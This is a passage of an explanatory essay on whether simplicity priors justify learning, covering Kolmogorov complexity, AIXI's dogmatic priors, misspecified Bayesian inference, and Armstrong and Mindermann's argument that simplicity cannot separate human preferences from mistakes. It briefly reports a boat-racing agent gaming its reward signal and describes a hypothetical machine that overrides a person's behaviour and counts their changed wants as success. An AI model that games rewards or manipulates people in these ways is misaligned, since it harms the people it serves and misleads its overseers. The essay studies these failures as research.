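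They do accept a weaker theorem, which needs no averaging. For any fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. In one textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible cases. There is then some situation in which its expected error is above 25%, while a different learner makes no errors.

An Occam learner with a fixed reference language is a rule of this kind, so the theorem applies to it. In some situations, this learner does badly and one with a different reference language does well.

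Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that there is still reason to prefer one method to another, because many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a set of hypotheses as its model and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the sample. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, its expected error is within 1.9 percentage points of the best in the set, whatever the true source of the data. Picking the hypothesis with the most errors would instead give an expected error within 1.9 points of the worst. So the first method is clearly better than the second when both use the same model. But this result doesn't justify the model itself, and for an Occam learner the reference language is part of the model.

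### What survives of the case for simplicity

Sterkenburg thinks a qualified argument for simplicity remains, but it concerns sets of hypotheses rather than single ones. A set is simple, in his sense, if it cannot fit just any data. The standard measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses in the set can label in every possible way.

Consider a class of rules of the form "this person eats any dessert with fewer than c calories", with one rule for each value of c. For any single dessert, one rule predicts that the person eats it and another predicts that they refuse it. For two desserts with different calorie counts, no rule predicts that the person eats the one with more calories and refuses the other. The VC dimension of the class is therefore 1, regardless of how long the individual rules are or what language they are written in.

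VC dimension does not always match ordinary ideas of simplicity. The set of sine waves of every frequency has only one adjustable number, but its VC dimension is infinite because the waves can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. A set of just a few very complicated curves has a small VC dimension because it contains so few curves.

Statisticians have proved that a learner can be sure of getting close to the best hypothesis in a set, whatever the source of the data, only if the set's VC dimension is finite. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the learner needs. Sterkenburg makes a means-ends argument that anyone who wants this guarantee has to keep the set simple. What people already know about the problem is a reason to make the set less simple, since a very simple set may contain no accurate hypothesis and, in the extreme case, a set with only one hypothesis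 leaves nothing to learn.

In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to regularization, the practice of trading fit against simplicity during learning. The user lines up a series of sets, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, then cubic ones, and gives each set a weight w in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The learner then minimises the error on the sample plus a penalty, which for m examples and an accepted risk of δ is proportional to

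√((VC dimension of the set − log w − log δ)/m).

The VC dimension measures how flexible the set is, while the term −log w depends on what the user chose to favour. If every set in the series contains a single hypothesis, every VC dimension is zero and the penalty depends only on the weights. With w = 2^(−L), this is the penalty in the Occam bound for noisy data, up to a constant. The length L in that bound therefore reflects only the user's prior choice, since a single hypothesis has no flexibility to penalise.

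Sterkenburg maintains that his argument justifies trading fit against simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. The argument seems to do so for sets of hypotheses, but it gives no reason to think that the shorter of two hypotheses that fit equally well is more accurate.

### How long a poor choice of language lasts

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually reply that the constant in the invariance theorem stops mattering with enough data. Records of a person's choices are finite and often short, so they may not contain enough data for this reply to hold.

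Suppose the shortest program for the process behind someone's yes-or-no choices is 1,000 bits long in one language and 11,000 bits in another. Solomonoff's result limits the total squared error of the learner's forecasts to 347 in the first language and 3,812 in the second. If the choices are in fact fully predictable, a forecaster who always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 per choice. At 20 recorded choices a day, that forecaster's total reaches 347 after about ten weeks and 3,812 after about two years. So for about two years, the bound in the second language doesn't rule out the learner doing as badly as a forecaster who always says 50%. The learner may well do better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

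Advocates of the approach accept this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) grants that the constants may make Solomonoff's predictor optimal only in the long run, and that other methods may beat it on short sequences. It proposes building in prior or common knowledge, which is sensible but makes the quality of early predictions depend on what somebody put into the prior.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the long-run defence conflicts with another defence of Solomonoff prediction. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of language by saying that all languages eventually lead to the same predictions, and they answer the worry that the predictor is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the full predictor.

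The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why. For any computable method that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence on which the method gets every bit wrong. At each step, we run the method on the bits so far and write down the opposite of its prediction. Because the method is computable, so is the sequence. Solomonoff's full predictor would therefore learn it, and some other computable method predicts it perfectly.

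The objection that such sequences are contrived relies on an assumption about people, whereas Solomonoff's result was attractive because it needed almost no assumptions. The objection assumes that nobody chooses dinner by working out what a particular program would predict and doing the opposite. This is plausible for most people most of the time, but less plausible for someone who can see the program's forecasts and resents them.

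The choice of language can do more lasting damage when the learner acts as well as predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI predicts with a Solomonoff-style mixture over computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Prediction has an invariance theorem, but Leike and Hutter show that there can't be a general one for AIXI.

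Their main example is a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. A suitable reference language gives this environment about 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, while every other computable environment keeps some weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent then expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it does, its observations are the same under this environment as under the ordinary mixture, so it never gets any evidence against the penalty.

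Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a bad prior because the data keep coming regardless of what it predicts. AIXI might never collect the data that would correct its prior. Leike and Hutter mention possible remedies, including an extra component that makes the agent explore. An assistant that acts on its guesses about what a person wants could have a similar problem. If its prior implies that leaving the cake within reach would be a disaster, it may never leave the cake there and find out whether that is true.

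Agreeing on a natural reference language might avoid this problem. Leike and Hutter report that researchers have tried to find one but that no one is close to an answer.

### When every hypothesis is false

A learner can also go wrong because none of its hypotheses is true, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose a person chooses cake or salad each evening, and an assistant considers only two hypotheses: the person takes cake 90% of the time, or 10% of the time. The person is actually equally likely to take either. Over 100 evenings, they take cake 52 times and salad 48 times. Each cake multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis by 9, and each salad divides them by 9. With equal priors, the final odds are 9^4, or 6,561 to 1, so the assistant is more than 99.9% sure that the person takes cake 90% of the time.

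More data makes this worse. The odds depend on the difference between the numbers of cakes and salads. A difference of 100 would be unremarkable after 10,000 evenings, and it would give odds of 9^100, or about 10^95, to 1. Two-part MDL has the same problem. After the first 100 evenings, the 90% account encodes the choices in 12.7 fewer bits than its rival, so MDL selects it unless its description is at least 12.7 bits longer than the rival's.

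A misspecified learner can also select the less accurate of two predictors. Suppose hypothesis A predicts the right choice 70% of the time but always assigns its prediction 99% probability, while hypothesis B is right 60% of the time and assigns its prediction 60% probability. Encoding the choices takes about 2.0 bits each with A and 0.97 bits each with B. After 100 choices, B's encoding is about 100 bits shorter, so MDL selects B. We could fix this case by adding a version of A that assigns its prediction only 70% probability, which would take 0.88 bits per choice.

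In Grünwald and Langford's classification example, more data never fixes the problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the model in that example as very artificial, but finds a comparable failure in linear models, which are among the most widely used tools in statistics.

It proposes to repair Bayesian inference by making the learner respond more slowly to data. A generalised version of Bayes' rule raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, so that the posterior is proportional to the prior times P(D|H)^η. Ordinary Bayesian inference has η = 1. In terms of code lengths, the learner minimises

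L(H)/η + L(D|H),

so at η = 0.1 each bit of the hypothesis counts ten times as much as a bit of the data. The paper also cites work by the statistician Tong Zhang, who found an example in which ordinary Bayesian inference behaves badly even though the true distribution is among its hypotheses. The trouble disappears for any η below 1.

In the cake example, η = 0.1 reduces the odds after 100 evenings from 6,561 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, which is much more reasonable. But if the numbers of cakes and salads differed by 100, the odds would still be about 3.5 billion to 1. Lowering η delays the problem, but the real remedy here is to add a hypothesis that the person takes cake about half the time. Lowering η also gives the prior more influence relative to the data, so it matters more which hypotheses have short codewords.

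This applies to models of human choice. For example, a model may assume that people make random errors at a constant rate, when they choose a flat carefully and a late-night snack carelessly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the usual justification for practical Bayesian methods is conditional, in that someone with reason to believe the model also has reason to expect good performance. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to ask how much worse the conclusions would be if the model is only roughly right. A very high posterior probability does not answer this question, since the assistant in the cake example had one too.

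### Weakness instead of shortness

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that learners shouldn't use description length at all. He accepts Leike and Hutter's result but attributes it to treating an agent's mind as separate from its world, with an arbitrary interpreter between them. In his framework, the agent is part of the world. A model is a set of statements, each true or false depending on the state of the world, and only finitely many statements are available because the agent's physical machinery is finite.

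Many models fit the same past data but make different predictions. Bennett recommends choosing the one with the greatest "weakness", which indicates how many tasks it can be used to complete. He presents a proof that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for optimal performance in his framework, and that minimising description length is neither. He also reports experiments in which choosing models by weakness worked substantially better than choosing them by description length. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, weakness is computable, because the framework's set of statements is finite.

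The argument is strongest when one model can complete every task that another can and some others, because the first model is then at least as good whichever task comes up. But suppose one model can complete ten tasks and another can complete three different ones. The first is better if all thirteen tasks are equally likely, but worse if one of the three comes up most of the time. Counting tasks weights them equally, much as Wolpert's average weights possible worlds equally.

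The count also depends on which statements are available. Bennett answers that the agent's physical machinery determines this, so it isn't arbitrary. But the designer of an artificial observer has to choose its sensors and circuits, and a different choice could change which model is weakest. This choice seems to raise the same problem as the choice of a code.

Weakness doesn't obviously help with preference inference either. The three accounts of the person who orders salad and then eats cake all allow the same choices, so they are equally weak if weakness is the number of choices an account allows.

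## The view that simplicity cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Many of the worries about codes would fade if everyone agreed on a reference language and had unlimited data. In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a complexity penalty would still fail to reveal what a person wants. They claim that in any ordinary programming language, some of the shortest accounts of a person's behaviour are useless as accounts of what the person wants, and that the account most people would endorse is considerably longer. They prove the first claim, up to a constant that depends on the language, but only conjecture the second.

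### An observer with nothing left to learn

In their setting, a person moves through a series of situations and picks one of a finite number of actions in each. Fixed rules, which may involve chance, determine which situation comes next. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a policy may depend on the person's whole history.

The observer knows these rules and the person's entire policy, so it could learn nothing new from any experiment. The policy covers what the person would order in every restaurant, how they would answer any question about their values, and what they would do when drunk, threatened or skillfully manipulated. Real observers know far less, but if simplicity isn't enough to identify the right decomposition even here, more data wouldn't help.

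In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent so simple that we can know its complete program. It presses the first of two buttons repeatedly, and changes buttons each time an outsider presses a switch. Someone who has read the whole program still can't tell what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

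Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this point by showing that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce the policy from some reward function belongs to at least one decomposition of that policy. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

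In the dinner example, suppose there are four reward functions, each ranking salad above cake or cake above salad separately for morning and evening. At each time, a planner takes the higher-scoring option, takes the lower-scoring option, takes salad regardless of score, or takes cake regardless of score. That makes 16 planners and 64 planner-reward pairs, and a code that treats all the pairs alike uses 6 bits for each. Sixteen of the pairs produce salad in the morning and cake in the evening, and each reward function appears in exactly four of those. An observer who initially gave each reward function a probability of 1/4 would therefore still give each 1/4 after learning the whole policy.

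To do better, the observer needs to know how probable the policy is under each reward function, which is

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R, p) × P(p).

The last factor is a prior over planners, which behavioural data cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise holds that every IRL algorithm must assume something about how policy relates to reward.

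Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no choices, but this is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. Two reward functions may also make the same actions optimal in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a fully rational agent in enough other environments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that a broad class of learners reveals only a preferred action in each situation, so some ambiguity can remain even when the observer knows a good deal about how the agent chooses. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is worse, because new environments don't remove it and the competing reward functions can be exact opposites.

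### The half-maximal regret bound

Theorem 1 would matter little if all the reward functions that fit a person's behavior led to roughly the same help. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much can go wrong.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied machines whose reward signal may be false. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon hitting the same targets, which gave it a high score while it lost every race. They proved that if the signal could be wrong in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people by treating human behaviour as the corrupted signal, a distorted version of what a perfectly rational person with the same preferences would do.

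The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. For rewards between −1 and 1 and any policy π that an assistant might adopt, it runs as follows.

1. Take the reward function R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and call their values M and m. Then M − m is the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function.
2. Let v be the value of π under R. Its regret is M − v.
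3. Reversing the sign of R reverses the sign of every policy's value. The policy that was worst is now the best, with value −m, and π has value −v. The regret of π under −R is therefore v − m.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

Suppose an assistant must serve one dinner, and the person's reward is either 1 for salad and −1 for cake, or the reverse. Serving salad risks a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under either reward function, and no policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a later theorem of the same form. In its simplest example, the agent's best option is to alternate between two states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is valuable.

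Everitt and colleagues didn't find their result surprising, because allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the truth. They took it as a reason to specify that connection. The bound also describes the worst case over all reward functions, including one in which the person wants to starve. An observer who gives such reward functions little weight may expect much less regret.

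But giving them little weight requires a prior. The usual response to no-free-lunch results is to adopt a simplicity prior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work for preference inference.

### Decompositions that anyone can build from the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate decompositions mechanically from the policy. Each is a pair that carries no useful information about wants or errors.

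- The indifferent pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.
- The greedy pair combines a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of both parts. Doing what the policy prescribes now gets −1, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

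The negative of a planner p maps each reward function R to the policy that p would produce for −R. Negating both the planner and the reward function in any pair, including the intended one, leaves the policy unchanged because the two minus signs cancel.

Suppose that the intended decomposition of the dinner example is the one on which the person wants salad and gives in to temptation.

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner | How an assistant would raise the reward |
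|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Orders salad in the morning and takes cake in the evening, whatever the scores | Nothing it does makes any difference |
| Greedy | 1 for ordering salad in the morning, 1 for taking cake in the evening, 0 otherwise | Takes the higher-scoring option both times | Leave both choices alone |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for ordering salad in the morning, −1 for taking cake in the evening, 0 otherwise | Takes the lower-scoring option both times | Get the person to order cake in the morning and eat salad in the evening |
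| Intended | 1 for salad and 0 for cake, morning and evening | Takes the higher-scoring option in the morning; takes cake in the evening whatever the scores | Keep the cake out of reach |
| Intended, negated | −1 for salad and 0 for cake, morning and evening | Takes the lower-scoring option in the morning; takes cake in the evening whatever the scores | Order cake in the morning |

All five pairs give salad in the morning and cake in the evening. The greedy pair is the familiar view that the person wants whatever they choose at each hour. This view also implies that someone who drops a glass or misreads a map wanted to, which is absurd, although the view sounds tolerant when applied to salad and cake.

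Each decomposition also determines which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large they are, since one can compare what the person did with what would have scored best. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy pair, every choice is a mistake of the same size. Under the intended pair, the person chooses correctly each morning and loses 1 each evening. For a real person, the size of the mistake under the intended pair would vary irregularly across almost every situation, and much of the argument that this pair has a long description depends on that irregularity.

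### What the propositions prove about length

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so they have to deal with the choice of reference language. They don't say which languages are reasonable in general. They ask only that a reasonable language can carry out six basic operations with short programs:

- f₁ attaches the zero reward function to a planner.
- f₂ attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
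- f₃ applies a planner to its reward function, which gives the policy.
- f₄ negates both the planner and the reward function.
- f₅ turns a policy into the planner that always returns it.
- f₆ turns a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it.

In most programming languages, finding the highest-scoring action takes only a loop, a comparison and a variable for the best score so far, so the requirement seems modest.

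Combined, these operations convert any decomposition of a policy into a degenerate one. The conversion F₁ produces the indifferent pair by applying the planner to the reward function to recover the policy (f₃), making the planner that always returns that policy (f₅) and attaching the zero reward (f₁). F₂ produces the greedy pair by recovering the policy, making the reward function for following it (f₆) and attaching the greedy planner (f₂). F₃ negates the greedy pair to produce the anti-greedy pair, and F₄ negates the starting pair.

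The F-complexity of a language is the most that any of these conversions can add to the length of any pair:

max over (p, R) and i of [K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R)].

A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c bits. Two results then follow quickly.

Proposition 7 is that, in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest decomposition of the policy.

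1. Let (p, R) be the shortest decomposition, whatever it is, and let its length be S bits.
2. It yields the policy, so F₁, F₂ and F₃ turn it into the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs.
3. Each conversion adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair has a length of at most S + c.
4. Each is itself a decomposition of the policy, so none can be shorter than S.

By Proposition 8, negating both parts of any decomposition (p, R) changes its length by at most c bits. The conversion F₄ turns (p, R) into (−p, −R) and adds at most c bits. Applying F₄ again restores the original, so the original is also at most c bits longer than the negated pair. If (p, R) is the intended decomposition, one with the opposite reward function is therefore about as short.

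As an invented example, suppose each basic operation adds 100 bits. The longest conversion uses four of them, so c is about 400 bits. If the shortest decomposition of a person's policy takes a million bits, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,400, which is 0.04% more. But the prior depends on the difference in bits, so a pair that is 400 bits longer than another starts with about 1/10^120 of its weight. Proposition 7 would still hold if the intended pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were 400 bits longer, and the prior would then overwhelmingly favour the intended pair.

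Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum length, but not that they are shorter than the intended pair. They are shorter if the intended pair exceeds the minimum by more than c bits. If it exceeds the minimum by 1,000 bits and c is 400, each degenerate pair has at least 2^600 times the prior weight of the intended pair. All the pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, so no behavioural evidence would change those odds.

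The sign-flip result is open to the same reply. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the prior could favour the intended pair over its negative by about 1,000 to 1. But that advantage probably has nothing to do with what people want. Some engineers write programs to maximise a reward, and others to minimise a loss. Changing the sign converts one into the other, and which is shorter depends on the conventions of the programming language. Nothing in the program specifies whether the person seeks or avoids the quantity it computes, so anyone who takes the shorter version to contain the true reward function is adding that interpretation themselves.

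### Running time and other measures

The greedy pair wastes computation, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. To score one action, its reward function runs the whole policy and checks whether the policy would choose that action. With 50 dishes on the menu, the greedy planner runs the policy 50 times to make one choice. A measure that also penalises slow programs might therefore count against the pair.

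Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. Let l be the combined length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and let t be the number of steps they take to produce the behaviour. The first measure, which goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is l + log t. The second is l + t, which penalises slow programs far more heavily.

Neither measure penalises the indifferent pair, because its planner never uses the reward function. It runs the policy once and takes about as long as the policy itself. Levin's measure penalises the greedy pair only slightly, since running the policy 50 times instead of once adds log₂ 50, or about 6 bits. The other measure would penalise it heavily, but a modified planner can avoid this if planners can read a reward function's source code rather than just call it for scores. The reward function is written as a recognisable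 wrapper around the policy, and the modified planner first checks for that wrapper. If it finds one, it runs the policy inside once and returns the resulting action, which is the one the greedy planner would have chosen. Otherwise it searches through the actions as before. The modified planner therefore gives the same output as the greedy planner in every case, and it is only slightly longer. The same change works for the anti-greedy pair.

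The result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs depends on an extra assumption about planners, and the proof is only a sketch. But the indifferent pair doesn't need that assumption, and a single degenerate pair near minimum complexity is enough to prevent simplicity from separating preferences from mistakes.

Other proposals penalise the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. Penalising the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, while penalising the planner alone favours the greedy pair. One might instead require the planner and reward function to have similar lengths, which excludes all three standard degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can combine degenerate pairs, using one in some situations and another in the rest, until the lengths balance.

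In the dinner example, a splice could use the greedy pair in the morning and the indifferent pair in the evening. Its reward function gives 1 for ordering salad in the morning and 0 for everything in the evening, when the planner takes cake regardless. This differs from the intended decomposition only in that salad has no value in the evening, so the assistant has no reason to keep the cake out of reach. Swapping the two halves gives something close to the account in which the person wants cake and orders salad out of misplaced duty. The form of these pairs does not mark one as sensible and the other as mechanical.

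The proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity, not to every kind of regularisation, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cautioned when he republished Armstrong's post in a series on learning human values. Shah thought the proof suggested, without proving, that the penalties machine learning uses in practice would also be insufficient.

A commenter on the republished post objected that one example is enough to dismiss the absurd accounts. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he evidently didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong answered that ruling out any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but very many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Excluding them all would amount to writing the intended reward function by hand.

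The count of 64 pairs illustrates his answer on a small scale. If we add the assumption that people never seek out the lower-scoring option, nine pairs still fit the behaviour. In four of them the reward function favours whatever the person chooses at each hour, in two it always favours salad, in two it always favours cake, and in one it favours the reverse of the person's choices. The assumption is sensible, but it lowers the probability that the person gives in to temptation from 1/4 to 2/9 and raises the probability that they never err to 4/9.

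### The conjecture that the intended pair is longer

Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, a decomposition that people would endorse is not close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove this, partly because nobody has exactly defined such a decomposition. A definition would nearly solve the problem, since one could then search for a decomposition that meets it. Armstrong and Mindermann give three qualitative arguments instead.

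Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a full account of human error must contain a great deal of detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, people's bids for various goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. An intended planner has to specify how strong this effect is for a particular person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must do the same for every other bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging other people's mistakes to social skills, which also feel easy but are very hard to program.

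This supports the claim that the intended pair is long, but not, by itself, the claim that it is longer than its rivals, because the policy is long too. A policy that covers every auction already includes the shifted bids for chocolate and wine, and the degenerate pairs must reproduce those bids. The comparison depends on how much information the intended pair needs beyond the policy.

Their argument from contingency is that if different well-informed people would split the same behaviour into wants and errors differently, then choosing one split requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of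 rational choice. The subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey also affects the values people report.

Armstrong later restated the argument in terms of information. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's full policy, so an observer has to get the rest from somewhere else. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a chocolate auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy. The auctioneer mentions a random number and describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". A bidder offers more for the milk chocolate, and offers more for either kind after hearing a high number.

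Armstrong lists six combinations of bias and preference that produce identical bids. The bidder may prefer milk chocolate and suffer from anchoring, or may have no bias but enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. They may even prefer dark chocolate. Suppose they value dark at 7 dollars and milk at 5, but hearing milk called "sweet" adds 2 dollars to their bid and hearing dark called "sour" takes 2 away. They then bid 5 for dark and 7 for milk. The effect of the words could be a bias or a real source of pleasure. Picking one of the six combinations takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't provide.

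Armstrong accepts that a human experimenter would learn something from another experiment, such as letting the bidder choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. But the experimenter would be assuming that people want money, pursue it fairly efficiently, and would avoid a known bias if they could. Without those assumptions, one can extend each account to cover the new result by adding another bias or another source of pleasure.

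The toy model shows that extra information is necessary, but only 2.6 bits of it, and the conjecture requires the total for a whole person to exceed c. It might not, because the policy includes everything the person would say about their own mistakes, and a short rule could recover the intended decomposition from those answers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the answers depend on how one asks and on what has happened to the person beforehand, so somebody would have to decide which answers count. This is a good reason to doubt that the rule is very short, though it doesn't show how long the rule must be.

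Their remaining argument is that people have long searched for a simple method without success. Economists tried revealed preference, an approach associated with Paul Samuelson that infers people's preferences from their choices. It often works well enough, but someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they agree, but nobody has stated the procedure precisely enough to program. Armstrong and Mindermann call this long failure indicative rather than conclusive. It seems to be the weakest of the three arguments, since the comparison is with a program for human behaviour, and nobody has found a short one of those either. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has objected that all three arguments are compatible with the intended pair being the shortest way of producing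 the policy.

### What the conference reviewers thought

The most detailed review that NeurIPS published of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper raised both of the main technical complaints. The reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the half-maximal regret theorem, and that replacing a corrupted reward signal with an unknown planner took little work. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the theorem and advised them to emphasize the failure of simplicity, calling it the "main novel and impactful contribution".

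The other complaint was about the constant C, which had to satisfy several inequalities at once in the submitted draft. The draft placed the degenerate pairs within a group of simplest pairs whose size grew exponentially with C, so belonging to that group means little if C is large. The draft also assumed that the intended pair's information about biases added more than 5C bits to the policy, and the reviewer thought the authors had chosen the number 5 to make the proof work. The response persuaded the reviewer, who raised the paper's score, that this information is complex even given the policy. The reviewer also asked for an upper limit on C, which was harder to provide. The published paper replaces C with F-complexity, which makes clear exactly what the constant measures, but it gives no figure and counts a language as reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

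Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human irrationality without reporting any experiments with people, and noted that existing IRL methods perform well in practice even though they don't recover the true reward. That description of the methods is fair, but it doesn't count against the theorems, which concern any possible record of behaviour. The last reviewer was enthusiastic and valued the paper as a reason to build better models of human error.

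### Same predictions, opposite advice

Simplicity priors seem to work well in science, where many theories also fit the same data. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why he thinks preferences are different. He compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, so their relative probability never changes. A physicist will prefer general relativity because it is simpler, but the choice makes no practical difference, since an engineer who used the angel theory to correct a satellite's clock would still get the right answer.

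Simplicity matters in science when two theories agree on past data but disagree about the future. The Occam bound and Solomonoff's result both concern this case, and they limit prediction errors but not regret. All decompositions of a fully known policy make the same correct predictions, so the guarantees apply equally to the intended, greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

Reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine that tries to maximise them to take opposite actions. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one account, the person would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, so a helpful machine would help them cut down. On another, the person is mistaken to avoid heroin, because they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, so the machine would give them heroin.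 With a suitable planner for each, both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

The choice of account matters even more if the machine can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can either leave someone alone or completely override their behaviour, like an extreme form of manipulative advertising. At least two decompositions fit everything the person does before and after the override. In one, the person is fully rational throughout, and their wants change to match their new behaviour. In the other, their wants stay the same and the machine forces them to act against those wants. A machine that adopted the first decomposition could make the person easy to satisfy and count this as a success, while perfectly predicting what they would do next.

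## The view that the simplest account of behaviour may be the intended one

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some useless decompositions of a person's policy are nearly as short as the shortest one, but they didn't prove which decomposition is the shortest. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the intended decomposition might be the shortest way to generate the policy, a possibility he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He doesn't believe the hypothesis himself, but he argues that Armstrong and Mindermann offer very weak evidence against it, and that their argument, if it worked, would work about as well against Occam's razor in physics.

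In an easy case, a chess program looks three moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best balance of pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns. There are far too many chess positions to list a move for each, so the shortest program that generates its moves is presumably the search plus the table of piece values. This is also a sensible decomposition of its behaviour into a preference for coming out ahead in pieces and a three-move search limit that causes its mistakes.

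The indifferent pair's planner always returns the policy, so its description must include the policy, and the shortest description of the policy is the search plus the piece values. The indifferent pair therefore contains the whole intended pair inside a wrapper, and the greedy pair contains it inside the reward function. If the search and the piece values take 5,000 bits and a wrapper takes 100, the degenerate pairs take about 5,100. They are close to the minimum length, as Proposition 7 requires, but the intended pair is the shortest, so a search through all decompositions in order of length would reach it first.

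According to Conjecture 9, nothing like this is true of people. Kokotajlo accepts much of what Armstrong and Mindermann say in support of the conjecture but thinks it does not refute his hypothesis. A large, messy neural network in varied surroundings produces a person's policy, so any program for that policy will be long. The intended pair can therefore be very long and still be the shortest pair that produces the policy.

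He also accepts that wants and biases together contain more information than the policy, but says that this is true of every way of generating the policy. He gives the example of a number written out as a row of nines. The phrase "20 digits of 9's" is shorter, even though it also contains facts about how to spell "digits". Even the indifferent pair implies facts about bias, because it implies that the person never makes a mistake. The policy's shortest description also contains extra facts, so if extra facts always made a description longer than the shortest one, the shortest description would have to be longer than itself.

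The long failure to find a simple model of human rationality need not mean that the intended account is more complex than its rivals. Physicists haven't finished searching for the true laws of physics either, and few people conclude that those laws are more complex than some rival set that fits equally well.

### Two zip files

Armstrong answered the point about information with an analogy to two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture, and the second unpacks into the same picture plus a very intricate extra one. The second file has to be larger unless the extra picture follows from the shared one. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the extra one stands for the facts about bias, meaning how large a mistake the person makes in each situation. For the degenerate pairs, the extra picture is blank or a single colour, because they imply no mistakes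 or the same mistake everywhere.

Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong has to prove. If the shortest program for the policy works by combining the intended planner with the intended reward function, the second picture adds almost no complexity. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said that someone would need to show a simple way of getting the facts about bias from the policy, and that nobody had.

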